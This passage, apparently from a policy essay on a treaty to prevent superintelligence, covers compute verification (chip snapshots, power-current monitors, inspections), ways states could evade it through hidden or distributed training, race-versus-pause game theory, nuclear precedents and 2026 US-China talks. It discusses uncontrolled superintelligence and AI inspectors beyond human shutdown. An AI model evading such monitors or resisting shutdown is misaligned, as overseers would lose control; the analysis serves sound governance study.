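In the earlier table, a hidden site with 100,000 H100s needs 117 days to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. At the same rate, it would need just over three years to reach 10²⁸, the amount assumed for the first superintelligence in an earlier worked example. States would have some time to find the site even if they missed it in their first search. They would have much less time if superintelligence turned out to need less compute.

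The draft lets investigators ask for a challenge inspection of a building they suspect. The country has to grant access within 24 hours, and officials may search people and vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. Each country has to accept up to 20 challenge inspections a year. If intelligence agencies narrowed the search to 200 equally suspicious buildings, 20 inspections would have only a 10 per cent chance of including the right one.

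A more serious weakness is that the treaty's Executive Council must approve each challenge inspection unanimously. Its first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by having both countries run independent intelligence efforts and giving them everything the inspectors learn. A veto would also look suspicious, but it wouldn't reveal what is in the building.

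### Confirming what declared chips compute

Once a data centre is on the register, inspectors still have to check that its chips are running existing models for customers, for example, and not training a new one. Much of the research on this goes back to Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, who designed a system with three parts:

- Software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model weights in its memory, in a form that an inspector can retrieve later.
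- The developer keeps a record of each training run that is detailed enough to prove which run produced those weights.
- Authorities monitor the chip supply chain so that nobody can build up a large stock of untracked chips.

An inspector can use the record to repeat parts of the training. Starting from one snapshot of the model, the inspector runs the declared code on the declared data and checks whether the result matches the next snapshot. Snapshots that don't fit any declared run would be evidence of a hidden one. Shavit's system does not monitor consumer devices and is meant to keep the developers' models and data confidential.

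Random checks would often be enough to catch a prohibited training run. Suppose a data centre with 10,000 H100s secretly devotes 5 per cent of its chip time to one. The run would take 23 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. If inspectors examine 60 snapshots chosen at random, the chance that at least one comes from the hidden run is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 per cent. But this works only if the chips save accurate snapshots and the developer can't fake a convincing record.

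Scher and colleagues say that a determined state could probably defeat the security of current chips, and they cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop security that could withstand one. Until then, their draft treaty relies on inspectors with continuous physical access to the chips.

#### Watching the current

Inspectors could also measure chips from outside. A chip's electricity use changes with the work it does, and an inspector can measure it with a sensor that doesn't rely on the operator's software. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes two earlier tests of programs trained on examples of permitted and prohibited work. One program identified AI training from a chip's electric current with 97 per cent accuracy, and the other reached 98 per cent using data from the chips' built-in sensors. Both did much worse against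 some disguises that were not in their training examples, with detection falling to 43 per cent in one case.

Kimpson instead recorded only permitted work and looked for anything that differed from it, so the monitor needed no examples of cheating. The test used 23.4 hours of recordings from a single Nvidia H200 chip running a small model. The monitor flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second periods that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds.

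It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. That is a good result for one chip, but at that rate a data centre with 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors could ignore most of them by looking for many chips that raise alarms together, because a large training run needs many chips at once. Nobody has yet shown how well this would work.

The monitor also depends on a recording that contains only permitted work. Kimpson found that if training contaminates that recording, the monitor can miss hidden training without any sign of failure. Inspectors would therefore need to supervise the recording closely. Kimpson did not test an operator who adjusts the disguise in response to the monitor, as a government that wanted to cheat would.

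Measuring a whole data centre's power use would need fewer sensors, but the evidence for this approach is weaker. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested a method for recognising training from a site's total power use, but only on simulated data because real recordings weren't available.

#### Equipment that both sides can trust

An American inspector may suspect a Chinese monitoring device of hiding violations, while a Chinese operator may suspect an American one of stealing secrets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses how an operator could prove that a cluster ran no undeclared work without using a processor that both sides have to trust. Inspectors would still have to check separately whether the declared work was allowed.

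If all these methods leave too much doubt, the draft requires the operator to switch the chips off, and inspectors check that they stay off. This is why Koopmanschap and Barten consider declared chips the more manageable part of the problem. Switching the chips off is technically simple but could be very disruptive, since hospitals, companies and armies may by then depend on the services they provide.

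### Several ways to catch the same violation

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification. One uses security features inside the chips. Two use outside equipment, with devices that intercept the data passing between chips and sensors that measure things like power. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and intelligence agencies.

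If each of the six layers independently missed half of all violations, only about 1.6 per cent would get past all of them. Baker and colleagues think the three layers that rely on people could offer some assurance with little preparation, but they expect states to find ways around the other three until there is much more research. With only the three human layers, 12.5 per cent of violations would go undetected. The true figure could be higher because these layers aren't fully independent. A small, loyal team that produces no whistleblowers will probably also lie well in interviews.

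A secret project is much more likely to be reported if many people know about it. Suppose each of them has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it in any given year. With 500 people, somebody almost certainly reports it within a year. With 50 the chance is 64 per cent, and with five it is less than 10 per cent. To make each person more likely to report, the draft protects whistleblowers and their families from retaliation and offers them asylum abroad. It also has investigators interview people who build and maintain data centres, as well as AI researchers.

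Like satellites, human sources therefore work best against large projects. Baker and colleagues limited their study to projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. A treaty that has to control clusters of 17 chips needs much more sensitive verification than they set out to show was possible.

The table shows how far each part of verification had got by 2026.

| Part of verification | State in 2026 | Main difficulty |
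|---|---|---|
| Records of who owns existing chips | Exist in part | Public research hasn't traced about a fifth of the chips |
| Satellite searches for large data centres | Exist | Small or deliberately hidden sites |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Exist for other purposes | Small, loyal teams |
| Tracking all new chips from the factory | Proposed | Access to every relevant factory |
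| Sensors that recognise training | Prototypes | Tests on individual chips or simulated sites |
| Training records that inspectors can check | Proposed, with research under way | False records |
| Devices that intercept data between chips | Proposed | Suitable equipment and methods of analysis |
| Secure monitoring inside chips | Some components exist | States that tamper with the chips |
| Checks on forbidden research | Proposed | Work that needs few people and little equipment |

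Most existing verification tools can find large projects. The tools inspectors would need to let data centres keep operating normally are mostly still prototypes or proposals. A treaty in 2026 would therefore have to rely, at least at first, on stationing inspectors in data centres and switching off many chips.

### Why a fixed limit gets weaker

Even a perfectly enforced limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would not hold AI at a fixed level. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the slowest of the estimates compared earlier. On that assumption, 16 chips that take two years to train a model today could train an equally capable one in eight months a year from now. After three years they would need 27 days, and after five years, three days.

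Inspectors could respond by requiring countries to declare smaller clusters. To keep up with a threefold yearly fall, the threshold would have to drop from 16 chips to about five after one year and to less than one after three years. Before long they would need to monitor ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and say it would be morally undesirable anyway.

#### Training over many sites

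A large training run used to need its chips in one place, because the chips had to exchange huge amounts of data at every step. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites average their results. If the sites average every 500 steps, they communicate about one five-hundredth as often. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that these methods often achieve a reduction of this size, which could make training possible over ordinary internet connections.

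A hundred sites with 16 H100s each could together reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a week, if the slow connections between them didn't reduce their speed. No single site would be large enough to attract attention. The draft would treat them as one illegal cluster because they work together, but inspectors would have to discover that they were working together. The chips alone would cost about $50 million, so this would be a project for a government or company rather than a hobbyist.

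Volunteers might also pool their computers. The paper gives the example of Folding@home, a project for simulating proteins, which had 280,000 graphics chips at its peak. Those chips were much weaker than H100s, and a project that recruits from the public is harder to keep secret.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) simulates training over several sites with slow connections and concludes that a requirement to register clusters makes evasion much harder and easier to detect. This is plausible because the organisers have to obtain many untracked chips, however good their connections are. One of the inspectors' simpler tools, suggested by Scher and colleagues, is to limit the speed of connections between chips so that a data centre can run models but not train them. But this works less well if training no longer needs fast connections.

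#### Computation after training

A limit on training also does little to restrict what people do with a finished model. A model that uses more computation on each answer can often solve harder problems, and many copies can work on a task together. A data centre could therefore become more dangerous even if nobody trains a model there.

Scher and colleagues accept that it is much harder to check that a model isn't doing dangerous work than to check that nobody is training a new one. In August 2025, they thought existing models weren't obviously capable enough for this difficulty to matter much, but developers have since released considerably stronger ones. They also warn that states should stop before anyone trains a dangerous system, because controls on running models would have to be more invasive.

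The draft treaty is poorly suited to a situation where somebody already has a superintelligence that others could steal. It allows undeclared clusters to have up to 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, which is enough to hold a model with more than a trillion weights at one byte each, with some room to spare. Nobody knows how large a superintelligence would be, but if it fitted into that much memory, someone could run a stolen copy on a cluster that inspectors weren't looking for.

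One copy of a superintelligence running on 16 chips would still be dangerous if it could design a weapon that nobody can defend against, even if it were far weaker than a controlled superintelligence with millions of chips. So once a superintelligence exists, a treaty would have to protect the weights at least as carefully as it limits training.

### Why the draft restricts research

Better algorithms gradually make any fixed limit on compute ineffective, so the draft also tries to slow algorithmic progress by restricting research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. It also restricts work on methods for training AI outside monitored facilities and on better AI chips, since more efficient chips would let a hidden data centre use less electricity. A division of the technical body would decide which projects to ban and which to allow under supervision. Research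 on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, could continue.

These restrictions also guard against sudden advances. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that a single discovery, the transformer, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate. Inspectors could prepare for a steady decline in the compute needed, but they might get no warning of a sudden drop. An entirely different approach to AI might need so little compute that counting chips would no longer help.

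Investigators would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and that only a few hundred people are critical to the most advanced work. Intelligence agencies could plausibly keep track of that many. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and tens of millions may have some basic knowledge of the field. A few of them could work on an unusual approach with ordinary computers and leave little evidence.

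A research ban could slow progress a great deal without catching everyone. Most researchers want to publish, earn a salary and stay out of prison, and ideas spread slowly when nobody can discuss them openly. If the ban cut progress from threefold a year to 10 per cent a year, the compute needed for a given capability would take about 12 years to fall threefold, which would give inspectors time to adjust. But a major discovery by a small secret group might end the delay abruptly.

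Interviews and employment records also reveal less if AI systems do the research. A data centre with permission to run existing models could use them to search for better training algorithms, with only a few people involved. Inspectors would then have to read the models' work, which may include the operator's most sensitive commercial and military secrets.

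## Why states would join such a treaty and how long it could last

Governments will accept a treaty only if they expect to do better under it than in a race to build superintelligence. What each government gives up depends on whether the treaty bans superintelligence for everyone or only for those who don't have it yet.

### Banning everyone's superintelligence or everyone else's

The MIRI draft treaty would keep people in charge only by ensuring that there is no superintelligence to control. It would ban everyone from building one, including the United States and China, which would run the treaty. If such a ban began after somebody had built an obedient superintelligence, its owners would have to switch it off.

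Under nonproliferation, states that already have a superintelligence keep it and stop everyone else from building one. Unlike a universal ban, this preserves a controlled superintelligence, but it creates a very unequal world. If the United States and China were the only holders, Brazil and Nigeria would have to give up building a technology that could multiply a country's wealth and military power. They would depend on the holders for a share of the benefits and have to trust both not to lose control.

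Leading states would give up the most under a universal ban, and Scher and colleagues accept that their proposed ban would end the American lead in AI. Other states would give up the most under a nonproliferation treaty, which would also need a rule for who counts as a holder. A state that expects negotiations soon therefore has a reason to rush its own project and finish before the cut-off date.

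Either kind of treaty has to cover nearly every country that could build a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too, they estimate that the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years. They expect most other states to follow the two powers. The United States and China could offer these states security and access to computing for permitted uses, and could sanction those that refused to join.

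### When racing stops paying

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple game to show that racing is not always a state's best choice. Critics of a halt argue that it is, whatever the other state does. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

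In the game, two states each choose to race or to pause. A state that pauses takes every precaution, so if it wins the contest, it wins safely. A state that races is faster, but if it wins, there is a 15 per cent chance that it loses control of its superintelligence, which is a catastrophe for both. The 15 per cent is a rough figure based on surveys of AI researchers. Each state's expected payoff is

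P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [s′(1 − W) − (1 − s′)C]

where s is the chance that the state's own victory would be safe (1 if it pauses, 0.85 if it races) and s′ is the same for its rival. A safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat is worth 1 − W, so if the winner's advantage W is 1, the loser gets nothing. C is the cost of a catastrophe.

Suppose the states are equally strong and W is 1. If both pause, each has a 50 per cent chance of a safe victory, which is worth 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, its chance of winning rises to 82 per cent at the lower of the paper's two levels of technological uncertainty. Racing is then worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C). When C is above about 1.6, this is less than 0.5, so neither state gains by breaking a mutual pause.

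Pausing alone is much harder to justify. A state that pauses while its rival races cuts its own chance of winning from 50 to 18 per cent and still suffers if the rival loses control. It pauses willingly only if C is at least 8.9.

The table, calculated from the paper's formulas, shows which outcomes are stable, meaning that neither state gains by changing its choice alone. It covers equal states and two sizes of lead.

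| Leader's chance of winning if both choose the same | Both race | Leader pauses, follower races | Both race or both pause | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | C below 1.6 | Never | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | C above 8.9 |
| 73% | C below 2.8 | Never | C from 2.8 to 4.3 | C above 4.3 |
| 88% | C below 1.4 | C from 1.4 to 3.6 | Never | C above 3.6 |

Verification helps most when racing and pausing are both stable, because each state is then willing to pause if it is sure the other has paused. When C is lower, at least one state would race even against a rival it knew had paused. Sharing the benefits of superintelligence would also help. If sharing lowers W from 1 to 0.7, equal states can sustain a mutual pause once C reaches about 0.8 instead of 1.6.

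When W is 1, C compares how much worse a catastrophe is than a rival's victory with how much better one's own victory is than the rival's. If the catastrophe is human extinction, most people would surely put C well above 1.6. But a government that saw its rival's dominance as almost as bad as extinction would have a C close to zero, and would race.

The game supports a temporary pause better than a permanent ban, because one state eventually wins even when both pause. To model a permanent ban, suppose that nobody ever builds a superintelligence if both states keep the ban, that each state values this outcome at v, and that a state that breaks the ban is certain to build one first. Each state then keeps the ban only if C is at least (0.85 − v)/0.15, which is about 2.3 if v is 0.5 and 4.3 if v is 0.2.

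States also need different motives to join a ban than to keep it. A follower with a 12 per cent chance of winning expects no more than about 0.1 from a race, even if it ignores the danger. It should welcome almost any ban that really binds the leader, though it may later be tempted to cheat. The leader expects 0.75 − 0.15C from racing, so it prefers a ban worth 0.5 only if C is about 1.7 or more, which means it has to believe in the danger before it signs.

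### Governments that don't believe in the danger

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see losing control of AI as harmful. They cite the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which drew more than 30,000 signatures, a 2023 poll in which 61 per cent of Americans said AI threatened humanity, and the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed that November at Bletchley Park in Britain. They also cite the government AI safety institutes that followed.

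Most of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, and it measures concern better than willingness to stop. Some of the policies cited also didn't last. President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety in January 2025.

Legislators have since gone further. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent American ban on superintelligence and a new cabinet department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes a similar effort in Britain. But these are only bills, and Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

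A more basic objection is that the game gives both states the same 15 per cent risk, while real governments disagree about it. Suppose one of two equal states puts the risk from racing at r and expects the same gain in speed as before. It will keep a mutual pause only if C is at least (0.388 − r)/r. The minimum C is still 1.6 for a government that puts the risk at 15 per cent, but it rises to 6.8 at 5 per cent and 38 at 1 per cent. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that differing beliefs could change their results and leave them for future work.

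At talks in Geneva in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal for limits as a trap. He also thought they were less convinced than Americans that very general AI would transform the world, and so less worried about losing control of it.

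It is hard to tell sincere doubt from bargaining. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, told the Los Angeles Times that he doubted Chinese claims of disinterest and thought China was behind because it lacked computing power. If he is right, Chinese leaders may understand the danger but act unconcerned to get better terms. American officials who suspect this have a reason to discount whatever their Chinese counterparts say.

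Goldberg reports in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* that governments' views of what makes AI dangerous differ sharply, particularly between developed and developing countries. A developing country that mainly fears missing out on AI may see a worldwide limit as another way for rich countries to keep it poor.

A convincing accident might make opinions converge. The Trump administration had shown little interest in talks with China, but in 2026 it discussed reviving them because Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking abilities, had caused alarm in both Washington and Beijing. However, an accident would have to be severe enough to frighten governments and mild enough for them to recover, and nobody can count on that.

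### What nuclear weapons suggest

On 14 June 1946 the American envoy Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, from uranium mines to the plants that make bomb material. No state could veto its own punishment for breaking the rules. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the system was working.

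The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first and refused to give up its veto. The UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it never took effect. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. The United States had been the only country with the bomb for four years, but it had not used force to stop others from building one.

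States negotiating over AI would again disagree about who should move first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to inspectors and stop its project while the Americans still had bombs. Even after destroying the bombs, the Americans would have known how to build more. A state that switched off its superintelligence would similarly keep much of what it had learned, and perhaps a hidden copy of the weights.

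The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which came into force in 1970, gives its members unequal rights. It recognises as nuclear powers the five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections. In return they get help with peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The members extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995, although none of the five has disarmed.

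| State outside the five | How it acquired weapons | Relation to the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | Probably by the late 1960s, never confirmed | Never joined |
| India | First test in 1974 | Never joined |
| South Africa | Built six bombs, then dismantled them | Joined in 1991 |
| Pakistan | First tests in 1998 | Never joined |
| North Korea | First test in 2006 | Joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 |

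President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them now. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was only part of the reason. Many countries also relied on American protection or never wanted a bomb, and bomb material, like advanced chips, was hard to make and therefore possible to control. Still, the record shows that an unequal arrangement can last for decades if most of the excluded states get something from it.

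The largest difference from nuclear weapons is that a single uncontrolled superintelligence might end other states' control over their own countries, if defences against it were poor. The world has survived every new nuclear state, and even North Korea's bombs, which made Asia more dangerous, didn't end any other state's control over its own country. Three states carried out their first nuclear tests in the 56 years after the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force. At that rate, the chance of going 50 years without another first test would be only about 7 per cent. Governments would probably enforce a superintelligence treaty more strictly, but they would need to prevent violations far more reliably than they did with nuclear weapons.

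Another difference from nuclear weapons makes a treaty on superintelligence easier. A government can control its nuclear bombs, so acquiring them can make the government safer. An uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten its own makers, and no sane government that understood this would want one. But many governments would want a superintelligence they could control even more than a bomb, and some might wrongly believe they could control theirs.

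States would also remember that Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear warheads on its territory in the 1990s in return for assurances about its borders, and that Russia broke those assurances in 2014 and again in 2022. A government with a working superintelligence would want a stronger guarantee before switching it off.

### Punishing a state that cheats

If inspectors discover a forbidden project, somebody still has to stop it. The MIRI draft relies on export controls, diplomacy, visa bans and economic sanctions, and in serious cases allows members to disrupt the project by other means. Severe punishment can partly make up for weak detection in deterring cheating. Suppose other states have a probability d of finding and stopping a secret project before it succeeds. A state can then expect no net gain from cheating if the punishment is at least (1 − d)/d times the gain from success. The punishment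 need only be a ninth of the gain if d is 90 per cent, but it has to be nine times the gain if d is 10 per cent. No sanction is that large when the gain is dominance over the world.

Sanctions are also slow. The UN Security Council first imposed them on Iran's nuclear programme in December 2006, and Iran agreed to strict limits in July 2015. The United States left that agreement in 2018 and bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. By contrast, a hidden data centre might finish a dangerous training run in months.

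Destroying chips and the factories that make them would give enforcers more time. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might then need ten years or more to rebuild the infrastructure. Their treaty would instead let most chips keep running, under monitoring, so that people could go on using existing AI. This makes the treaty easier to accept but gives enforcers less warning if a member decides to leave.

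Force has delayed some nuclear projects and pushed others into secrecy. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded by expanding a secret programme that inspectors uncovered only after the Gulf War of 1991. An Israeli air strike on a Syrian reactor in 2007 was more successful. Neither country had nuclear weapons, and nobody has used force to disarm a state that did.

The Soviet Union shows that a great power can break an arms treaty without being punished. It signed the 1972 convention that bans biological weapons, then built the largest secret biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of workers. The convention had no inspections, but even if inspectors had found the programme, the Soviet Union could have vetoed any Security Council resolution against it, and its nuclear weapons ruled out an invasion.

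Probably only the United States and China could hold each other to the treaty. If one cheated, the other could resume its own development, impose heavy economic losses or sabotage the cheater's project. Resuming development, the obvious response, works badly if one side fears catastrophe more than the other does. In the game with equal states, a government whose C is above 8.9 would keep pausing even after its rival had started to race. Knowing this, a less worried rival could cheat without fear of starting a race.

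A treaty can restrain weaker states by force, but it restrains great powers only while they want it to survive or fear what the others would do. This is a serious weakness if one uncontrolled system is enough to cause disaster. A singleton would not have this weakness, because by definition it could overrule any of its members.

### What the United States and China had agreed by the end of 2026

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Washington in September 2026. The American account of the meeting announced a channel for communicating about incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with its next exchange due by November. Trump's officials use "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the dialogue is less ambitious than its name suggests. War on the Rocks (2026) points out that the arrangements don't restrain development in either country and have no means of verification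 or enforcement.

The incident channel was still not working in mid-November, Reuters reported, as cited in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The two governments may also have little to send through it. No federal law requires American AI companies to report safety incidents to the government, according to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need such rules and then have to agree which incidents were serious enough to share.

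Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, later told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement. In the much vaguer Chinese account, published in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said that AI should always remain under human control.

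TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Even if both armies kept the agreement, both countries could still build a superintelligence.

Other news that month pointed towards competition. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China objected. The United States and nine partners also signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. A treaty would need chip controls much like the existing American ones, which China currently sees as a weapon against it. Chinese leaders would have to believe that the same controls had become a neutral way to monitor everyone.

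Calls for stronger rules continued after the meeting. On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked member states to create an independently overseen framework for AI risks by the following year, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. On 30 November OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities until developers can show that their safeguards are good enough. It cited the competitive disadvantage of its own September pause as a reason for common standards, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI's reasoning fits the moratorium game, in which pausing is much easier when rivals pause too.

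Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published ideas for American legislation on the same day, including a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop its successor. But he called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build AI first, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports. His objection applies mainly to a unilateral pause. A verified treaty would also stop authoritarian states, if they could be made to comply.

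Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thinks the September results may be close to the most that US-China relations currently allow. He thinks China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up. Small steps can still lead to larger agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and in 1987 they signed a missile treaty with extensive inspections on each other's territory. But those 24 years may be much longer than the time left before someone can build a superintelligence.

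### Whether a treaty could last for ever

Arms treaties between great powers have rarely lasted that long. The United States left the treaty limiting missile defences after 30 years and the 1987 missile treaty after 32. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted longer, but any member can leave with three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests.

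Scher and colleagues intend their ban to be temporary, lasting, possibly for decades, until researchers had a long record of solving alignment problems and broadly agreed that their methods worked. Governments might then set up a single, globally monitored project to build a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues admit that the ban might fail sooner, and that leaders who suspected a secret project would have to weigh the danger of waiting against the danger of building a superintelligence themselves.

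States could let either kind of treaty lapse once defences were good enough. Under nonproliferation, the holders' obedient superintelligences could help build those defences. A universal ban might have to last much longer because people would have to build them without that help. But nonproliferation exposes the world from the start to the risk that a holder loses control of its superintelligence.

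A permanent treaty would need its members to keep wanting it through changes of government, economic crises and wars. Generous sharing would reduce the temptation to leave, and spreading chip factories across several countries would make a sudden exit less useful. Neither would protect the treaty if someone discovered how to build a superintelligence with ordinary computers.

Superintelligent inspectors could examine every data centre continuously, search for hidden ones and read confidential records without passing the contents to any human. They might also anticipate discoveries that would make evasion easy. Human inspectors with weaker AI would not have these advantages, and under a universal ban anyone who cheated successfully could have a better system than the inspectors. A treaty that used superintelligent inspectors would have to exempt them from the ban, which would make it a kind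 of nonproliferation treaty with the treaty body as a holder of superintelligence.

The members would then have to decide who could switch the inspectors off. If any member could do it alone, a government that planned to cheat would switch them off first, although this would at least warn the others. If all the members had to agree, one member could keep faulty inspectors running because it liked the fault's effects. If nobody could do it, the inspectors would be outside human control, like an unchangeable AI that guards a deal between two governments. If a majority could do it, and the inspectors could also stop whatever they found, that majority would have power over every government in the world.

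## Forms a single global authority could take

Whoever commands superintelligent inspectors has much of what a world authority would need. Premise 4 is that only an authority able to prevent rivals everywhere and indefinitely can keep humans in control, and premise 5 is that such an authority is a singleton. Testing these premises requires asking what abilities the authority would need and what kind of body could have them.

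### What preventing rivals requires

An authority that prevents uncontrolled superintelligence would need four powers:

- It must find dangerous projects anywhere, including in countries that refuse to cooperate.
- It must stop those projects before they finish.
- It must resist capture by people who would misuse its powers or switch it off.
- It must outlast changes of government in the countries that support it.

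If one failure is enough to end human control, an enforcer would have to stop every attempt to build an uncontrolled rival. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects working on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries. Suppose an enforcer faced 72 serious attempts a year. If it had a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping each one, it would have about a 3 per cent chance of stopping them all for fifty years. If its chance of stopping each one were 99.99 per cent, its chance of stopping them all would be about 70 per cent. Punishment should deter most people from trying, but those who tried anyway would probably be the best at hiding.

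If the authority resists capture and outlasts governments so well that no new government can weaken it, no new government can correct it either, even when it is making a terrible mistake.

Bostrom's singleton can set taxes and draw borders, which none of the four powers requires the authority to do. But an authority that even the strongest states can't capture or abolish comes close to having the singleton's other power, the ability to prevent any threat to its own supremacy.

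| Form | Can it find and stop rivals? | What could end it? | Is it a singleton? | Do humans keep control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A nation that wins the race | Yes, if its lead is large enough | A coup or a change of policy at home | Yes, once it uses its lead | Yes, but only its own leaders |
| A joint project with exclusive rights | Only with its members' help | Members that quarrel or leave | Only if it can overrule its members | Yes, jointly |
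| A treaty body with its own force | In small states, but perhaps not in great powers | Members that withhold money or troops | Only if it can overrule great powers | Yes, jointly |
| An AI guardian | Probably better than the others | A fault in the guardian | Yes | Not over the guardian |

### A nation that wins the race

A country could become the enforcer by getting a superintelligence first and using it before anyone catches up. It would need a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes how some experts expect this to happen. AI systems take over AI research, and the country with the best systems improves them fastest, so its lead keeps growing. It then uses them to develop weapons, such as missile defences that make nuclear retaliation useless or cyberattacks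 that prevent it. Eventually it can disarm any opponent with little loss to itself and shut down every other AI programme by threat or by force.

The same lead in time becomes a larger lead in ability as progress speeds up. Suppose a follower always stays three months behind. If effective compute doubles every month, the leader has eight times as much as the follower. If it doubles every week, the leader has about 8,000 times as much. Even the larger lead might not be decisive against a well-hidden nuclear arsenal, for the reasons Fearon gives.

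The lead might also never grow that large. Hoffman points out in *Paths to singleton* that the leading developer may earn most by renting out its AI, which rivals can then use to build their own. Secrets may leak, and copying a method that works is easier than discovering it. Further improvements may also cost more than they earn until the economy grows, which gives others time to catch up. A leader could avoid some of these pressures by keeping its AI to itself and devoting it entirely to self-improvement. But it would give up revenue, and rivals that noticed would have good reason to be alarmed.

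The winner of a race to superintelligence might not need to attack its rivals. In 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed that the United States build a clear lead and then offer China and others a deal. They would accept limits on superintelligence, and in return the United States would share the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in their affairs. It could also use part of its lead to do extra safety work. Amadori and colleagues note that people who favour such plans don't confidently predict an American victory.

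Rendall and colleagues argue that a race for this kind of lead carries three risks. A country may lose the race, the race may start a war, or the winner may lose control of its superintelligence.

They doubt that leaders would readily start a war with a nuclear power over a technology many of them regard as science fiction. But leaders might think differently once a rival's AI was visibly improving itself. The United States has risked nuclear war before, over Soviet missiles in Cuba. A state that was falling behind might also let computers decide when to launch its weapons, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent.

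Racing increases the risk of losing control because developers have less time for safety research, keep more secrets and cooperate less. They may also disagree about what is safe, in which case the least cautious developer decides for everyone.

Aschenbrenner's plan therefore requires the United States to win, avoid a preventive war, keep control of its superintelligence, get China to comply without unacceptable sacrifices, and care about a safety regime once it is dominant. If each of these five conditions had an 80 per cent chance of holding, given that the previous ones held, the chance that all five would hold would be only about a third.

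Rendall and colleagues add that it isn't clear that China is racing towards superintelligence, and that American talk of a race could push it into one. If they are right, trying to become the enforcer would help create the rival the enforcer is supposed to stop.

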